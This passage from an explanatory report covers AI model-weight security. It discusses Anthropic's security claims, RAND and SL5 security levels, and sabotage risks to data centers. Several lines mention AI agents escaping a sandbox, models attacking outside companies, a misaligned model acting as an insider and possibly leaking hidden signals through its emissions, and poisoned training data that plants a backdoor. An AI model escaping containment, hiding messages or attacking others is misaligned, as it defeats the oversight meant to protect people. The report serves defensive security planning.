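Before the May 2025 revision, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic. The word "sophisticated" in the current exemption is misleading, because the Risk Report defines it by access instead of skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval still hinders them, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop them. It says defending against such insiders,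 and against states with new kinds of attack, would take more investment than it has made.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier plans, gives another reason to doubt that the company had fully reached SL3 in early 2026. That February, the company considered a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models only through an interface instead of handling the raw weights. RAND expects such interfaces at SL3, but some staff were presumably still working with raw weights at the time.

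Anthropic chose two other projects, a small-scale model of a research environment under extreme security and a method for checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The second helps more against tampering than against theft.

In May 2026, Anthropic delayed the first phase of the research environment to speed up a broad program of smaller security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic was using its prototype to measure how much the extra security would reduce productivity, but it gave no figure. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

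Anthropic's main security goal is now to complete "a strong majority" of its planned improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own data centers. A majority seems a weak target, since Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link.

The changes Anthropic announced in August 2026 dealt largely with how it tests and trains models, because they followed its models' attacks on outside companies. Live monitoring of AI agents might also catch a thief who was using one, but it does not replace controls on human insiders.

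### Other developers and outside estimates

Other developers have mostly published promises about future models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied committed the developer to protecting weights from more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. These commitments do not show how good a company's security is today.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels on RAND's own scale, which makes it the easiest to compare, but doesn't claim the company has reached them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of security control for models it rates High, such as access management and several layers of defense, without giving a RAND level.

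In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical, which gives the company wide discretion over how much protection to provide. xAI went further in its August 2025 framework, claiming that its security was already good enough to stop motivated non-state attackers. That would be close to SL3 protection against outsiders, but xAI offered little evidence for the claim.

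Outsiders have made rough estimates of developers' security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published its level. About a year later, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3.

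The two estimates are consistent with steady progress, but they come from different people and neither is an audit. SL3 also looks high for Anthropic, which excludes its best-placed insiders from the threats it aims to protect against. The rating may also be high for other companies that have published less.

Incidents offer some independent evidence of developers' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorized people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The breach points to a weakness in how Anthropic controlled access through outside firms, whose security even SL2 requires it to review. It does not settle Anthropic's level, because reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

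OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026 through flaws in one shared service. SL3 requires two independent layers around the weights because a company has to expect flaws it doesn't know about. OpenAI may have protected its weights better than its sandbox, but it clearly had not applied that principle to both.

### RAND's SL3 standard

A standard could make these claims easier to check by turning a goal, such as stopping a criminal gang, into requirements an auditor can test. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present one under the title "RAND SL3 Standard" at an online workshop on July 22, 2026, according to the workshop program (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of its effort to develop standards for secure AI data centers, which the US government's AI Action Plan calls for.

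The text of the SL3 standard does not appear to be public, so it is unclear how far it departs from the 2024 benchmark. To be useful, the standard would have to specify some of the details on which RAND's experts disagreed, such as how many people may have access to the weights. The program also included a talk on SL5 but none devoted to SL4. A company that wants to go beyond SL3 may therefore have to work from RAND's benchmarks for the higher levels, on which the experts disagreed more.

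### Levels for protecting know-how

A company that reaches SL4 for its weights can still lose the research ideas behind them in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels (ISLs), which use the same five classes of attacker. Each ISL builds on the matching level for weights, because a thief can learn some of a company's techniques from the weights. A company might still choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

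ISL1 adds little to ordinary security. Its measures include software that monitors important computers for signs of an attack. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company has a set procedure for employees who leave. It also controls whether its secrets go into its models' training data, because the models might later reveal them.

The restrictions become noticeable at ISL3. The company labels documents by sensitivity and divides its research into compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement. Researchers cannot use personal devices or removable drives for AI work. Software limits screenshots and copying, and monitors employees for unusual behavior. The company also has to stop people from reading screens through its windows.

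ISL4 sets strict rules on employees' foreign travel, requires them to report certain relationships and allows remote work only from approved, fixed locations. Compulsory vacations help the company notice irregularities that an employee's constant presence had hidden. Offices need soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, and AI coding assistants have to run on local machines. The company may also plant false information in documents to help trace leaks.

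Reaching ISL5 would probably require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which ideas deserve which level, because that depends on each idea's value and the cost of protecting it.

Compartments may hinder research more than protecting weights does, because they keep researchers from learning what their colleagues have discovered. A narrow interface can protect a weights file while researchers carry on with much of their work. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation common in secret US government programs would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. ISL3 is less extreme, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach it while still looking like an ordinary business.

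## What would it take to withstand the most capable states?

SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system, in the wording reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". Some of these operations could therefore succeed even against a site that reached SL5.

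In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security strategists, published version 0.1 of a standard for this level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with advice from AI companies, former government officials and data center operators. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief by name, but caution that this does not imply that either endorses everything in the draft.

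The draft has 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of controls, which means it fills in existing entries with the details SL5 requires. For example, the catalog limits unescorted access to people with a suitable clearance, and the overlay specifies which clearance.

### Why start with buildings, chips and staff?

A company may need years to build a shielded facility or train a team that can vet employees properly, whereas it can change its password rules in a day. Chips also take years, because the designer has to include security features before sending the design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version to requirements like these, which take a long time to meet. Later versions will draw on existing high-security rules for most of the other controls. By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model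 Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls that a company could adopt step by step within six to 12 months.

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to work at SL5 now.

The draft's main scenario is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design depends on this assumption because a network with no outside connections can't serve the public. If the company also sold access to the model, it would need copies outside the protected network, and a thief would probably target those.

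Under the draft, a company has to protect not only its model weights but also its research and software, the data it feeds to models (which an attacker could poison) and the models' outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). It has to guard against tampering and disruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a possible insider. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for that danger, but they expect most of the defenses against states to help.

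### The air-gapped network and the weight enclaves

All work on the protected models happens on one air-gapped network. The network can connect several buildings, such as a data center in Texas and an office in San Francisco, through encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Strictly speaking, a cable between two cities is a connection through the outside world, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can be made secure enough against a state.

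This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the machines that read the weights directly to train, run or study a model. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves.

Only approved code runs in an enclave. Someone tests a program and signs it with a cryptographic key, and the AI chips run only programs with a valid signature. Researchers can't type a command and see what happens, the way they can on an ordinary research machine. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the air-gapped network, where unreviewed code may run in confined machines.

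Suppose an AI model running inside the enclave designs an experiment. It writes a program, which leaves the enclave as text through a narrow connection. A confined machine outside then runs the program. If the program is malicious, it is on a machine with few privileges and no model weights.

Outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions to models, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. An air gap doesn't keep everything out, because a company that trains models always needs new data, software and equipment.

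### Red Zones and electromagnetic shielding

Every machine on the air-gapped network, including the workstations in the San Francisco office, has to be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the rules US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where people handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Pipes and ducts may not leave gaps.

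People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Phones, cameras, microphones and anything wireless are forbidden. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secrets are lying open in the room, or within 15 if they are locked away. A researcher who used to connect from home would have to come to one of these rooms to work.

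Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and causes small changes in the current it draws. With a sensitive antenna, or a tap on the power line, a spy can sometimes work out what a computer is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and the defenses against it. Red Zones need radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply. Racks that process protected weights also need their own shielded cabinets, which have to weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold reduction in power, so:

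100 decibels = 10¹⁰, a reduction of 10 billion times

A one-watt signal inside a cabinet would be a ten-billionth of a watt outside it. The cabinets also partly protect against the models, because an advanced model might be able to vary its computer's emissions to send a hidden message.

Experts disagree about whether all this is worth the money. In the RAND study of algorithmic insights, some cybersecurity experts from outside the intelligence community questioned the need for shielded and soundproofed facilities, while most experts from within it considered them essential. The intelligence experts are more likely to have seen such attacks, since states rarely publicize them. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. A 100-kilowatt rack needs thick cables and a steady flow of coolant, and signals can escape through each opening made for them.

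### Five levels of trust in staff

The standard gives every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to what the employee can reach.

| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; confidentiality agreement; new check every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
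| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references; must report travel; needs a second person's approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company; new check every 13 months |

At every level, employees fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Each level keeps the obligations of the levels below it, so a SenL-5 custodian also has to report travel and foreign contacts.

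Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including a technician from the chip supplier, needs a SenL-5 escort who never leaves them. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must also approve any operation on the weights.

These rules take a lot of staff. Keeping two people in one room around the clock means filling two posts for 168 hours a week:

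2 × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 8.4

The company would need at least nine SenL-5 employees working 40-hour weeks for each room, not counting cover for holidays and illness. AI hardware fails daily at a large site, so repair crews would constantly need escorts. SenL-5 is supposed to be a small group of custodians, but if every office workstation is in a Red Zone, each researcher needs either SenL-5 status or an escort. A later version may have to create a less strict kind of Red Zone for offices.

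### How slow does the outgoing connection have to be?

The last barrier around an enclave is a hardware limit on outgoing data, as at SL4. It should work even if a thief has beaten every other defense without anyone noticing. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit per second takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

The limit also restricts useful work. The last column of the table shows how many AI agents could send text out of the enclave at once if each wrote 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token.

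| Limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Agents that could send text at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 625 |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 6 |

(The SL4 example in the last section used 10 kilobytes a second, which is eight times faster than 10 kilobits.)

A limit of 1 gigabit per second is almost useless against theft, and a limit of 10 kilobits per second would stop most automated research. If the company wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date, the limit can be no higher than about 250 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 160 agents. The standard does not set a figure because the right limit depends on the model's size and how long its secrecy matters.

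A company can make better use of a slow connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, combining results inside it, and moving machines that need a lot of data into it. If nine tenths of the text were reasoning, removing it would let ten times as many agents use the same connection. The protected model could also send out only a plan and let a weaker model outside write the program.

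A thief could halve the size of the weights file, and the time needed to send it out under a limit on outbound data, by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight. This would somewhat reduce the model's quality. If a company kept the same weights in four enclaves, a thief inside all of them could take a quarter from each and finish four times sooner, so the limit should apply to all copies together. The limit also works only while a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

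### What the limit leaves unprotected

Limiting the speed of outgoing connections does little to protect algorithmic insights. Even at 10 kilobits per second, an attacker could send out a two-page description of a training method (about 5 kilobytes of plain text) in four seconds.

To prevent this, a company would need measures like those in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fifth level for insights (ISL5). All work and conversation about the most sensitive ideas would happen in approved secure places. Researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret projects.

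The limit also doesn't apply to data carried out on a portable drive. Copying a terabyte to a fast drive takes minutes, so the company has to rely on its ban on outside devices, its two-person rule and searches at the exit. And the limit doesn't stop an attacker who wants to damage or alter the weights instead of copying them.

### Why the limit hampers training across several sites

Companies sometimes train one model at several data centers because no single site has enough power. Each site works on different data, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the others. These changes, called gradients, take up about as much space as the weights. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, a site would send about two terabytes per exchange, which would take about 50 years at 10 kilobits per second.

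Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who carries two terabytes once a day moves an average of about 185 megabits per second, so the main problem is how often data must move. No courier could keep up with ordinary training, in which the chips may exchange gradients every few seconds or minutes. One exchange every 30 seconds amounts to 2,880 a day.

Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients by courier once a day. They don't know whether it would work and have asked for other ideas. Until someone finds a method that works, a company that wants to train a frontier model at SL5 may have to build one site large enough for the whole training run.

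### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing, which RAND already expects at SL4, hides the weights from a machine's operator even while the chip is using them. It relies on a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Anthropic describes how the technique can protect customers' prompts and answers, a model's weights and architecture, or both.

The owner of the weights needs proof that the environment is real before sending them. The process, called attestation, works roughly like this:

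1. When the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it is loading.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built in at the factory.
3. The owner's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, and only the protected environment can use it.

Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, says that a cloud provider and a model's owner can then work together without having to trust each other. The owner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

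Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips do not meet SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the protected environment of the ordinary processor beside them to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who broke into that processor could undermine the protection on the AI chip. At SL5 the AI chip has to control its own memory and block access from the rest of the machine.

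Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the makers do not promise that a chip will keep its secrets from someone who opens it or attaches probes. That may be acceptable for a bank renting computing power from a well-known cloud company, but it is a serious gap if a foreign state might get a technician into the building. SL5 chips need tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, and might erase their secrets when they detect an attack.

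An attacker could also steal the weights by combining operations that are harmless individually. One approved operation might copy a block of numbers, and another might send a result out of the chip. A normal job needs both, but an attacker who controlled their order could send out the weights piece by piece. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip check that operations run in an approved sequence. The alternative is to merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. Thiergart and colleagues consider both approaches promising, but they don't yet know whether either suits the full range of training and research.

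A company may also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Google's did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 compared them in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A thief could go after the copy on the least protected chip.

Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA reports that, in its own test, confidential computing on its Blackwell chips slowed an open model, Qwen 3.5, only slightly. The test covered running the model but not training one.

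### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Skeptics, including some of RAND's experts, doubt that any company can protect a file in daily use from a state that makes stealing it a top priority. The company has to let people, data and equipment into the site, and a state has years to find one weak point among them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that three important parts of their design may be inadequate: vetting by private companies, screening of incoming data, and long-distance links.

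The usual reply is that SL5 doesn't have to be perfect, because delaying an attacker for long enough may be sufficient. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of operations on this scale, so they may also direct their effort elsewhere if a target is harder to attack.

This reply is reasonable, but delay is worth less when several states are trying. Suppose a site has an 80% chance of withstanding each state's operation. If three states try independently, the chance that it withstands all of them is only about half:

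0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The 80% figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one because nobody appears to have built a complete SL5 site. For now, SL5 is better understood as a list of the most promising defenses than as a demonstrated level of protection.

Companies may also adopt a weaker version and still call it SL5. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its Red Zones, whereas a government body would certify an intelligence agency's. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. An outside certifier would make the label more credible.

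### Is the cost in research speed too high?

The experts in RAND's insight study disagreed sharply about whether the secrets were worth the expense of protecting them, including lost productivity. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those who worried about the expense mostly accepted that weaker measures would not stop a state. No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow its research.

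The task force proposes that companies prepare now and decide later whether to impose the restrictions. A company that builds the right rooms and orders the right chips can keep working as usual until a model becomes dangerous enough to justify them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo makes the same case for the country as a whole and argues that preparing does not in itself slow AI progress.

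Preparation still costs money, and the company could easily switch to SL5 too late. Someone who copied the weights in March still has them after the company activates SL5 in September. To protect a new model fully, the company has to switch before it trains the model, when it knows least about how dangerous the model will be.

Another way to reduce the cost is to protect less. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, asked what an AI data center would look like if its designers began with the losses they most wanted to prevent and removed every unnecessary feature. They chose fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted deliveries and very few people on site, and accepted that the center would work only intermittently and with delays. They see little promise in the usual approach of building a general-purpose data center and adding security controls.

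RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design along these lines for sites that only run finished models. The design uses data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND thinks such a site could be built today with proven technology. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for most other work.

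A site like this avoids the problem of training across several locations and spares researchers most of the inconvenience. But it protects a model only once the model arrives, and a thief could steal it earlier from wherever the company trains it.

### Can a private company vet staff as a government does?

A government checking someone for a clearance can search intelligence records and prosecute an applicant who lies on the form. A company can use only sources it can legally access, and it can usually do no more than fire or sue someone who lies. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it monitors employees. Many AI researchers come from other countries, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to vet them to an equivalent standard.

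They describe their five levels as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance program, and say that companies may need the government's help, which could come through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Two-person access makes up for some of the weakness in vetting.

Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent. Private companies run most American nuclear plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to screen workers, including with an FBI criminal history check, before giving them unescorted access. Nevo suggests that AI companies may need similar exceptions to employment law. Nuclear screening is a good model for technicians and guards, but it is less suited to researchers because they change employers often and rival companies compete to hire them.

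*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI labs cannot adopt the necessary security culture, for cultural and economic reasons, and that a project this important needs a new data center with security built in from the start. A new building would solve the shielding problem, but most of its researchers would presumably still come from the same labs.

### Nevo's national program

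Nevo doubts that companies will pay for SL5 on their own. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind rivals that didn't. He therefore proposes a two- to three-year "sprint" led by the White House, covering software, hardware, staff, facilities and security operations.

The government would first study whether it could upgrade existing sites. Next it would build small pilot centers that run models but don't train them. These could test equipment, serve government clients and, in an emergency, securely house models that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would then build full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the national laboratories.

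That is roughly what the Abilene site cost, so much of the money would probably go to the chips and buildings that any big AI data center needs. The added cost of security may be much smaller than the total, but Nevo doesn't give a figure for it.

The NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would stage attacks on important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, break-ins and deception. These exercises would provide evidence that is missing from the dispute over whether such attacks can be withstood. A successful attack would prove that a site was vulnerable, while a failed one would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a foreign state might know a method that the Americans don't.

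The program would also bring the government much closer to the models. RAND designed SL4 and SL5 with foreign states in mind, so neither level would give a company much protection from a government that owned the building.

### Progress on prototypes

The task force is now working with frontier labs on mock SL5 data centers and planned to build a prototype within the year, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The work includes physically testing components and measuring how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Anthropic is taking similar measurements with its own research prototype. RAND's design for running finished models had not yet been built in August 2026, when RAND recommended starting on detailed plans and prototypes.

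A mock data center can test whether people can work under these rules and whether the equipment fits together, but not whether the defenses would keep out a thousand skilled attackers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest year the task force hopes companies will have the option of switching to SL5. If both happen on schedule, a company that then decided to switch would need up to six more months, during which its most valuable model would have weaker protection.

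## How are the computers and the building protected from sabotage and attack?

Most of the measures at SL4 and SL5 exist to stop a thief from getting the weights out. An attacker who wants to weaken a company, or a country that relies on it, may not need a copy. He could alter what the computers produce or stop them from working. Security engineers therefore distinguish three kinds of loss:

- Loss of confidentiality: someone copies the weights or other secrets.
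- Loss of integrity: someone alters a model, its training data or the firmware, which is the software built into a machine's own chips.
- Loss of availability: the equipment stops working, or nobody can get at the data.

Measures against theft do little to prevent sabotage or attack. A cap on outgoing data doesn't block an incoming command to delete a model, and encryption keeps a thief from reading a file but doesn't stop anyone from erasing it.

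Altered models can be very hard to notice because the system keeps running. Suppose an attacker secretly adds training examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. The model would still pass most ordinary tests.

A developer can protect a finished model with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from every byte of the file. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so a computer can detect tampering by checking the fingerprint each time it loads the weights. But the developer takes the fingerprint after training, so a model trained on poisoned data would still have a valid one.

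### Threats inside the computing environment

In NIST draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers to find the dangers that the differences create.

Cloud operators often divide an accelerator among several customers. If the operator doesn't clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the data left behind. A malicious customer could also slow down other customers' jobs, or run jobs designed to strain the power supply or cooling.

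Sharing also exposes models to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. Researchers have shown that it works on GPUs and can make a model much less accurate. One bit can matter a great deal. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a parameter of 0.5 into:

0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

Memory that corrects single-bit errors is the usual defense.

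Many networks between accelerators use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This saves time but bypasses the software that would normally check and record the access. If a company trains one model at several sites, attackers could also intercept the traffic between those sites.

Baseboard management controllers, the small processors that let administrators restart machines remotely, have had flaws that leak passwords or give outsiders full control. From there, an attacker could reach the boot firmware, which starts the machine before the operating system loads. Malicious code in the firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. A customer who rents a whole machine, with none of the provider's software in between, might also leave such code in the firmware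 for the next customer.

Storage systems take in large amounts of outside data, some of which may be poisoned. Developers also build on other people's datasets, models and software libraries because making their own is expensive. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub.

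Some errors that look like sabotage are accidents. Defective chips sometimes pass the factory's tests and then give wrong answers without warning, a problem Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption. Google screens its hardware and adds software checks and redundancy to catch such errors. The same checks might catch a clumsy saboteur, but a company that finds a wrong result may not know at first whether a defect or sabotage caused it.

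### What NIST's draft proposes and leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network. They also recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can modify, to protect against altered firmware. It checks the firmware's signature before the machine starts, then the firmware checks the operating system, and so on. These checks stop unapproved code from running, but they would not catch flaws in approved code or malicious code signed by a supplier.

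They also want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, and want operators to record who changed which data and model versions. After an attack, investigators can also use those records to identify the last good version.

The draft's measures for keeping the computers available are spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints. A method called dynamic replay recomputes only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed, so the job doesn't have to restart from its last checkpoint. This suits the hardware failures that occur daily at a large site, but it would not help if fire destroyed the building.

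Guo and Tomlinson call their list a foundation, and it sets few limits that an auditor could measure. They describe threats from suppliers and insiders but leave the details, and everything about the building itself, to other NIST work. The draft therefore offers little help against the attacks that have put data centers out of action in 2026, which came from above.

### How an attacker could use the power and cooling controls

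An AI data center can fail while all its computers are intact. An attacker who got into the operational technology that runs its pumps and chillers could simply turn the cooling off. The time before a rack overheats is roughly:

seconds = kilograms of water × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C ÷ kilowatts

If cooling water stops flowing through a 100-kilowatt rack that holds 20 kilograms of it, the water warms by 30°C in about 25 seconds. The 20 kilograms is an invented figure, and the metal would absorb some of the heat. Chips normally slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so the most likely result is a halt and the loss of any work since the last checkpoint.

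An attacker could also cause lasting damage by making the coolant so cold that moisture condenses on live electronics, or by tampering with the charging limits of the backup batteries. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly reconnected it out of step with the grid.

Operators can limit this danger by putting the controls on a separate network with no route from the internet or the researchers' machines. A one-way link can carry temperature readings out without letting commands in. The weak points are the connections that suppliers use for remote maintenance and the laptops that technicians plug in. Separation also doesn't stop a customer from making thousands of chips start and stop together, because the resulting electrical disturbance travels through the power cables.

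Automation may make it harder to keep computing separate from building systems. The program for NIST's July workshop listed a talk on AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. Such agents need connections between these systems, which security engineers would rather keep apart.

Manual overrides let staff run a pump or close a valve by hand, regardless of commands from the network. In the example above, nobody could reach the valve within 25 seconds, so the first safeguard has to be automatic and independent of software, such as a thermal switch wired directly to the power supply. Overrides are more useful afterward, for restarting the site while the control system may still be compromised. They require trained staff on duty, even at night.

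Practice appears to lag behind. Jim Black, a security architect at Microsoft who chairs an industry advisory board, says in Security Systems News' *Data centers under siege* that power and environmental monitoring often run on outdated platforms. He also sees no cohesion between physical security, cybersecurity and the building's controls. The teams responsible for these three areas can work together without connecting their networks.

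### Parts from abroad

A saboteur can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, warns of backdoors in cables, cooling equipment and power systems as well as chips. It considers parts made in China especially risky. Depending on these parts is also risky because China could stop selling them.

IAPS wants the US Department of Commerce to identify which important components come from China and discourage their use through import rules and export licenses. It also proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, add two managers to work on AI hardware and physical supply chains.

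Buying elsewhere would reduce both dangers, but IAPS concedes that products from other countries may be vulnerable too. A stock of spare pumps and transformers protects against a supply cutoff, but the spares may contain the same backdoor as the originals. Inspection can find a backdoor, if the inspector knows what to look for and checks enough parts. If someone has tampered with 1% of a large shipment, the chance that a random sample of n parts includes at least one of them is:

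1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 39% for 50 parts and 95% for 300. A big operator may be able to take apart 300 power supplies, but nobody will take apart 300 substation transformers.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Banks, a payments company and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

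Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a site by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with independent power, cooling and networks. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, which the company had designed to survive the loss of one.

AWS began repairs and used software workarounds where it could, according to *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026). It prioritised restoring its main storage and database services, because many other services depend on them, and told customers to back up their data and consider moving elsewhere.

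*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, but those whose only copies were in several Bahrain zones lost their data, even though they had followed the usual advice for surviving a technical failure.

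There appear to be no public reports that the strikes interrupted the training of a large AI model, though some customers may have been running AI software on the affected servers. In the longer term, the strikes may affect where companies build. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt AI complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as its first tenant. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by BenLurkin (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, reports that OpenAI still had not signed a lease as of mid-September, but does not establish that the strikes were the reason.

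### The strikes in Ukraine and Russia

On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

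Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the Kaluga site's capacity as 63 megawatts, a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American AI campuses. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. Several days later, two of the three sites were still out of service, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, which relays Politico's reporting.

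According to Freedom Bunker's *Russian Tech Giant Yandex’s Connectivity “Collapses” As Kiev Targets Data Centers* (2026), Russia's digital minister said that backup systems and capacity elsewhere had kept operations running, and he discussed protecting the sites with the Defense Ministry. The article also cites an estimate from the newspaper Kommersant that repairing server equipment could take up to six months.

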